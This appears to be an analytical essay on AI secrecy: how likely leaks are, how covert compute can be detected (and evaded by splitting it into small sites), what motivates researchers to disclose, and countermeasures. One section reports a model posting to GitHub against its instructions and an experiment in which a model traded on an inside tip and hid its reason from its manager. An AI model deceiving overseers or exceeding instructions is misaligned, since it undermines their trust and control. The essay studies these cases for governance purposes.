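Compartments reduce N, the number of people who know the secret, but those who still know it have more to tell. At Vector, the Soviet virus institute, only 30 of 4,200 employees had the clearance that revealed its purpose. With Grimes's lowest p, 4,200 people would have a 27 percent chance of exposing the secret in 18 years, while 30 people would have a 0.2 percent chance. If each of those 30 is 100 times as likely to expose it, their chance rises to 20 percent. That removes most of the apparent benefit of compartments, without counting the employees who guessed the institute's purpose.

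Compartments mainly limit how much leaks. If 5,000 informed people are divided equally among ten compartments, each compartment has a 46 percent chance of a leak over three years at the higher p. At least one will almost certainly leak, but the chance that all ten do is only about 0.04 percent. Compartments therefore protect a complete design far better than they hide a programme's existence, which a single fragment may reveal.

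This calculation fails if anybody can see across the compartments. Hagen notes that the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets worked for the same institutions and came across the evidence without having taken part. N should therefore include systems administrators, auditors and anyone else who could find the evidence, even if they are not on the access list.

### Signs that need no informer

Grimes's formula leaves out discovery by outsiders. Such discovery may be the greater risk for a large AI project, because its machines are hard to hide. Researchers have mostly studied detection for use under treaties, where states would accept some inspections. A rival without a treaty would have to rely on what it can observe or steal.

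**Power and buildings** are the most visible signs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the electricity use of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. A state could generate that much away from the public grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce comparable amounts, but cooling equipment would still be visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

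A full national effort would be far above that size. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a US project could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Outsiders would see the buildings but might not learn what the machines were doing, as there were already about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023. Inspectors with access to a site could find out more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in a workload declared as ordinary use of a finished model. The test caught most long disguised runs within a day, but somebody first has to know about the site and install the meter.

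A developer could instead divide the work among, say, twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would use about 6.5 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines this kind of evasion and recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers. Building underwater would hide a finished site from satellites, but not its construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) recommends watching the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables, because a finished site would be much harder to find.

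Chip purchases leave records, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The rest include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million belonging to smaller companies or unknown owners. However, Epoch AI had traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific facilities. If just 300,000 chips were truly unaccounted for, they could fill 30 hidden sites of 10,000 each.

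Construction and supplier records can connect these clues. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining suppliers' documents, infrared images, news reports and social media posts, then inspecting suspicious sites. It acknowledges that a well-hidden site with good security could still escape detection.

**Researchers' careers** can also expose a programme. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks the people able to advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an intelligence service to notice unusual hiring. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors scientific literature for signs of nuclear work, and a sudden stop in publishing can be as revealing as a paper, as Georgy Flerov recognised in 1942. Such a stop reveals less in AI now that leading companies leave many of their methods unpublished.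 Only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor researchers' employment, while six would use satellites.

Scher reviewed 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and judged whistleblowers and intelligence gathering likely to be the most effective against covert projects. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers' families and financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report financial wrongdoing. Physical signs are little help in detecting small-scale research. According to work that Scher cites, about half the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

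Automated research would also reduce the number of people who could leak. At the higher value of p, a covert project with 500 informed people has a 46 percent chance of exposure over three years. If AI systems did most of the research and only 50 people needed to know, the chance would fall to 6 percent. Outsiders trying to detect the project would then depend much more on finding its chips.

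## How motives to disclose differ in AI, and which measures carry over

An insider's chance of exposing a secret depends on why they might talk, though Grimes assumed the same small chance for everyone. AI researchers have some reasons to talk that satellite engineers and Army machinists did not. Several of these reasons lead to legal acts, such as changing jobs or publishing a paper, and measures designed to catch spies may do little about them.

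### Why Americans have spied

The most detailed figures come from Herbig's 2017 study for the US Defense Department, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*. Herbig grouped 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences by when they started, and assigned each a main motive.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
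| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Ideology has no separate row because Herbig counts it under divided loyalties, meaning commitment to another country or cause above the United States. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, for example, spied for Cuba for three decades without pay because they believed in its revolution.

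Some of the rise in divided loyalties comes from a change in the mix of cases. Traditional spying for a foreign government made up 95 percent of cases in the 1980s group but 78 percent in the latest group, which includes more leaks, export offences and economic espionage. Herbig also points to easier travel and communication, and to a larger share of sensitive jobs being held by people with foreign ties. When she includes secondary motives, the desire for recognition rises from 2 percent of all motives in the first group to 13 percent in the latest.

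Spying usually pays badly. Among people who began spying after 1989 and whose payment is known, 68 percent received nothing and nobody received as much as $1 million. Even those who wanted money could want it for more than what it bought. Aldrich Ames later said the cash mattered because he saw it as a sign that he was not a failure.

These figures cover only people whom the authorities identified, and Herbig's coders had to infer motives from published accounts. The figures also leave out foreign citizens, so they would exclude someone like Linwei Ding. Leakers are a small minority in the data, but according to an essay on the psychology of leaking published by the CIA, leaking has become a leading threat since 2003, partly because of new technology.

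### Leaks that suit the government

Prosecutors never charge most leakers. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, eight of them under Obama. The usual explanation is that investigators struggle to identify leakers and that trials may reveal more secrets. Pozen, a law professor who interviewed officials and journalists, argues that the government also tolerates leaks because they are useful to it.

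Senior officials often want to release information without taking responsibility for it. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers would know that the remaining anonymous stories were official messages and would trust them less. Leaks also satisfy some of the demand for openness from Congress and the press. Pozen thinks much of what people call leaking falls between authorised and unauthorised disclosure, because nobody has clearly approved or forbidden it.

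This tolerance depends on rank. Senior officials may talk as long as they do no serious harm to the country or the President's agenda, but junior employees are not allowed to disclose anything. The White House can discipline a senior leaker quietly by shutting him out of sensitive work. That threat meant nothing to Chelsea Manning, a private who had never been part of an inner circle, so formal punishment matters more for people at her level.

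Sagar (2013), replying to Pozen, puts more weight on legal, technological and political constraints that he says are easy to underestimate. Records Pozen requested suggest that the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury had not imposed one administrative penalty for a media leak in several decades. This fits either view, since the departments could have been unwilling to punish leakers or unable to find them. Tolerance may have declined since then. The American Constitution Society (2017) noted that the first Trump administration had signalled it would pursue leaks to the press aggressively.

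AI companies that do classified work deal with officials who are used to this system. The unnamed official who gave reporters a milder account of the Mythos test may have had his superiors' approval, while an engineer who gave the same account without permission could have lost her clearance.

### What might make an AI researcher talk

The clearest difference from the Cold War is that AI researchers have a legal market for what they know, which satellite engineers lacked. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* reports that Meta has offered $100 million bonuses to experts at other companies, and that one founder claimed to have been offered $1.25 billion over four years. Even if the second figure is exaggerated, legal offers are far larger than anything the recent spies Herbig studied earned.

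A job offer can also be a cover for espionage. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, hoped to become a well-paid consultant when he retired. His friend Tai-Shen Kuo said he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners. Kuo paid for trips to Las Vegas, and Bergersen gave him classified information that he believed was going to Taiwan but that went to China. An AI researcher could make a similar mistake about who is behind a promising start-up.

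**Publication** is another incentive that the builders of spy satellites did not have. AI researchers make their names with papers and conference talks, and someone who has spent two years on secret work has little to show the next employer except what they say in the interview. Companies have become more restrictive about publishing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. No known leak was clearly motivated by a wish for scientific credit, so this motive probably does more to encourage indiscreet conversations than deliberate leaks.

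Companies disclose a good deal themselves because they need customers and investors, a motive General Groves did not have when he ran the Manhattan Project. The commentary site The State of AI argues that talking about extreme risk used to be cheap marketing for Anthropic because it set the company apart as the safety-conscious laboratory. In a prospectus, however, a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. Chinese developers have gone further and published their model weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), this cost them revenue but won them trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition. When executives talk about a new model in public, their staff may find it hard to judge which related facts are still secret.

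**Fear of catastrophe** can matter more to people than large sums of money. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned publicly that September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Someone willing to give up that much money would be hard to buy off, though Coxon is not known to have leaked any secrets. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had similar worries, although they deny leaking. The same fear could also lead someone to help a rival. Theodore Hall gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union partly because he thought an American monopoly was dangerous.

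**Objection to military use** has already caused leaks at an AI company. In March 2018 Gizmodo, citing unnamed sources, revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The employees who talked to reporters could reasonably conclude that publicity worked. Google has since returned to classified work, so the conflict could recur with more serious secrets involved.

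**Loyalty to another country** probably matters more in AI than it did in earlier US programmes, because so many leading researchers grew up abroad. Herbig's figures cover only Americans, so they can't be used to estimate how much more. Coercion has almost disappeared from her recent cases, but a researcher with parents in an authoritarian state may be easier to threaten than the people she studied. Foreign birth alone is a poor guide to who will disclose secrets, as the cases of American insiders at the NSA and the CIA showed.

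### What keeps researchers quiet

Shares are probably the strongest commercial restraint on leaks. Employees who hold them lose money if a rival catches up, and those who leave early forfeit whatever has not vested. The effect weakens once they can sell. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). The listing will eventually let many of its staff sell their shares and reconsider where they want to work.

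Patriotism can discourage leaks much as it did among the engineers in Danbury, at least for Americans who see AI as a contest with China. Researchers who don't share that view may still think the knowledge is too dangerous to spread. American physicists withheld their uranium papers in 1940 before anyone ordered them to. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, says he removed company secrets before sharing his proposal with an outsider. People who fear AI therefore seem more likely to disclose accidents and ignored warnings than training methods, which would help another company build the same thing. Methods are more at risk from people who move to a competitor.

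### China's travel limits

China has responded by restricting researchers' travel. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May 2026 that some people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long applied this rule to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. Officials choose people by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported in September 2026 that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the number of people affected.

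Separate rules that took effect on September 15 let the authorities stop citizens who violate technology export regulations from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The authorities can also bar people who engage in illegal activities abroad from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

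Travel limits make defection harder and give foreign recruiters fewer chances to meet researchers in private. They don't prevent video calls or moves between Chinese companies. They may also drive away the people they are meant to keep, because engineers who want an international career have a reason to leave before they become important enough to be restricted, and Chinese researchers already abroad have a reason to stay there.

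In October the Chinese government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some very large or highly ranked models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences. For now, China restricts some of its researchers while its companies publish many of their weights, whereas American companies guard their weights closely but their researchers can resign and travel freely.

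### Disclosure without a human motive

An AI system can disclose information even if no person wants it to. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, against its instructions. For security purposes this is closest to an accidental exposure, though the model was doing a job that a trusted employee would normally do.

Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They describe an experiment in which a language model traded on an inside tip and hid the real reason from its manager, despite having information that the company disapproved of insider trading. They think such behaviour can be explained without assuming that the model meant to deceive as a human would.

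A model has no debts to investigate and no fear of prison, so vetting and legal penalties have no direct equivalent. Other controls work whatever the cause of a leak. A company can limit which files an AI agent may read, block its connections to public sites and require a person to approve anything it publishes. These limits matter more for agents than for most employees, because a company may run thousands of copies of a model and the same fault could appear in all of them.

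### Compartments and clearances

Compartments worked at Oak Ridge because managers could divide uranium production into physical steps, and an operator could run one step without understanding the rest. Some AI work, such as preparing data or maintaining servers, can be divided in the same way. Research on new methods is much harder to divide because researchers don't know in advance which combinations of ideas will be useful.

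Compartments can also create leakers. Pozen describes how the White House responds to leaks by giving fewer people access. The officials left out feel aggrieved and talk more freely to the press, so the insiders restrict access further. He thinks this happened under Nixon and George W. Bush. In an AI company, an excluded researcher could also join a competitor. Managers could avoid some of this by setting up compartments before a project starts, so that nobody loses access they already had. Governments could keep their compartments small by protecting only their own data and military applications and leaving the general model to the company. Many weapons programmes similarly depend on open industries and keep only the last steps secret.

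Clearances depend on government records, a workforce made up mostly of citizens, and enough time to investigate. Frontier companies have none of these unless they work for the state. Herbig found that clearances also cover a smaller share of offenders than they once did. To make vetting useful in AI, the government would have to warn companies about particular applicants, and allied governments would have to help check foreign staff. Companies would also need to repeat the checks after hiring.

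### Isolated sites and monitoring

The scientists at Los Alamos accepted fences and censored mail because their country was at war and no competitor was offering them a fortune to leave. Isolation still did not stop the spies among them from reaching their couriers. An isolated AI site could protect weights well but would be harder to staff, and researchers who disliked the conditions could resign and take their knowledge of the methods with them. A national emergency would make recruitment easier, but a government that wanted such a site could not count on one. It would probably have to offer fixed-length contracts, very high pay and the free internal discussion that Oppenheimer insisted on.

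Monitoring has worked best when counterintelligence could watch the buyers. Surveillance and tips make up about three-fifths of the known detection methods in Herbig's cases. The FBI could watch a few Soviet missions, but it can't watch every recruiter, investor and journalist who might want to hear about a training method. Monitoring the spread of methods would require a company to listen to conversations, which would drive researchers to personal phones and make them less willing to report concerns. Companies would do better to monitor large transfers and unusual access, and to rely on the government for warnings about foreign intelligence services.

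### Penalties and cover stories

Long sentences are less common than famous cases suggest. In Herbig's latest group, 62 percent received prison terms of less than ten years and 6 percent received life. The threat of prison worked on HEXAGON's engineers partly because they knew that everything about the satellite was secret. AI employees work with a mix of published science, trade secrets and ordinary skill, and a court may not decide which is which until years later. A company could make the law more effective by telling staff exactly which methods it considers secret.

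Congress could make it a crime to disclose any frontier AI secret, but this would mostly deter conscientious employees. POGO's *In Defense of National Security Whistleblowers* discusses a "public accountability defense" proposed by the law professor Yochai Benkler, who observes that whistleblowers in other fields tend to be seen as helping to correct mistakes, while those in national security face prosecution. New penalties for AI leaks would need such a defence if the public is to keep learning about serious dangers.

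Cover stories have succeeded when the secret work looked like something ordinary, as Biopreparat's did. AI is well suited to this because a data centre training a covert model looks much like one serving customers. But colleagues who understand AI would be harder to fool than plant operators in Tennessee, and discovering the deception might turn an employee into a whistleblower. A listed company also takes a legal risk if it lies to its investors about important parts of its business. A cover story could hide a small government project for some years, but it would be unlikely to hide a company's main research.

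### Dissent channels and planned disclosure

Internal complaint channels work when the person who receives a complaint can change the decision. They suit employees who fear a catastrophe or object to a military contract, but they don't remove the motive to disclose secrets that comes from a rival's job offer. Project Maven is a discouraging precedent because employees complained both internally and to the press, so nobody can say which persuaded Google not to renew the contract. AI companies would have to give staff an independent person to complain to, and that person would need a security clearance to hear complaints about classified work.

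Of the older measures, planned disclosure is the most likely to carry over, because AI companies already publish a great deal. The Air Force used it successfully with the F-117 because it knew roughly which details to keep protecting, whereas Groves misjudged which details to protect when he released the Smyth Report. An AI company could announce that a model is harder to monitor without explaining the design that makes it so. It could also promise to publish methods after a set delay, which would give researchers the credit they want once the information had lost most of its value. When a model has a dangerous new ability, the company could first tell the officials and organisations that can prepare defences, then the public. Planned disclosure requires executives to disclose bad news as reliably as good news, and they have commercial reasons not to.

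### When secrecy hides a danger

One objection to nearly all these measures is that people who could correct a safety problem may never hear of it. Secrecy nearly caused a fatal accident in the Manhattan Project. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the Oak Ridge plant and found workers storing uranium solutions in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but did not know that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the danger arose. The Army agreed, and the plant changed its procedures.

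Defenders of secrecy can answer that Segrè was the kind of cleared outside reviewer who can fill the gap, since he found the problem without the public or the Germans learning anything. Adding 20 such reviewers would also raise a project's chance of exposure over three years by only 2.4 percentage points at most, using the higher risk estimate derived from PRISM (409 in a million per informed person each year). The risk estimate may be too low for people who can see across compartments, since a foreign intelligence service would have more reason to recruit them.

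The answer is convincing only if reviewers can do what Segrè did. He visited the plant, recognised a danger that its managers had missed, and reported it to someone the Army could not ignore. AI reviewers would need to choose what they inspect, talk to staff without the company's approval, and take their findings to an official who can stop the work. OpenAI's current agreement with Apollo Research does not let reviewers speak freely with employees outside an approved group. Twenty people will also miss some errors that thousands of outside researchers would catch, particularly if the company chooses the reviewers and can decline to renew their contracts.
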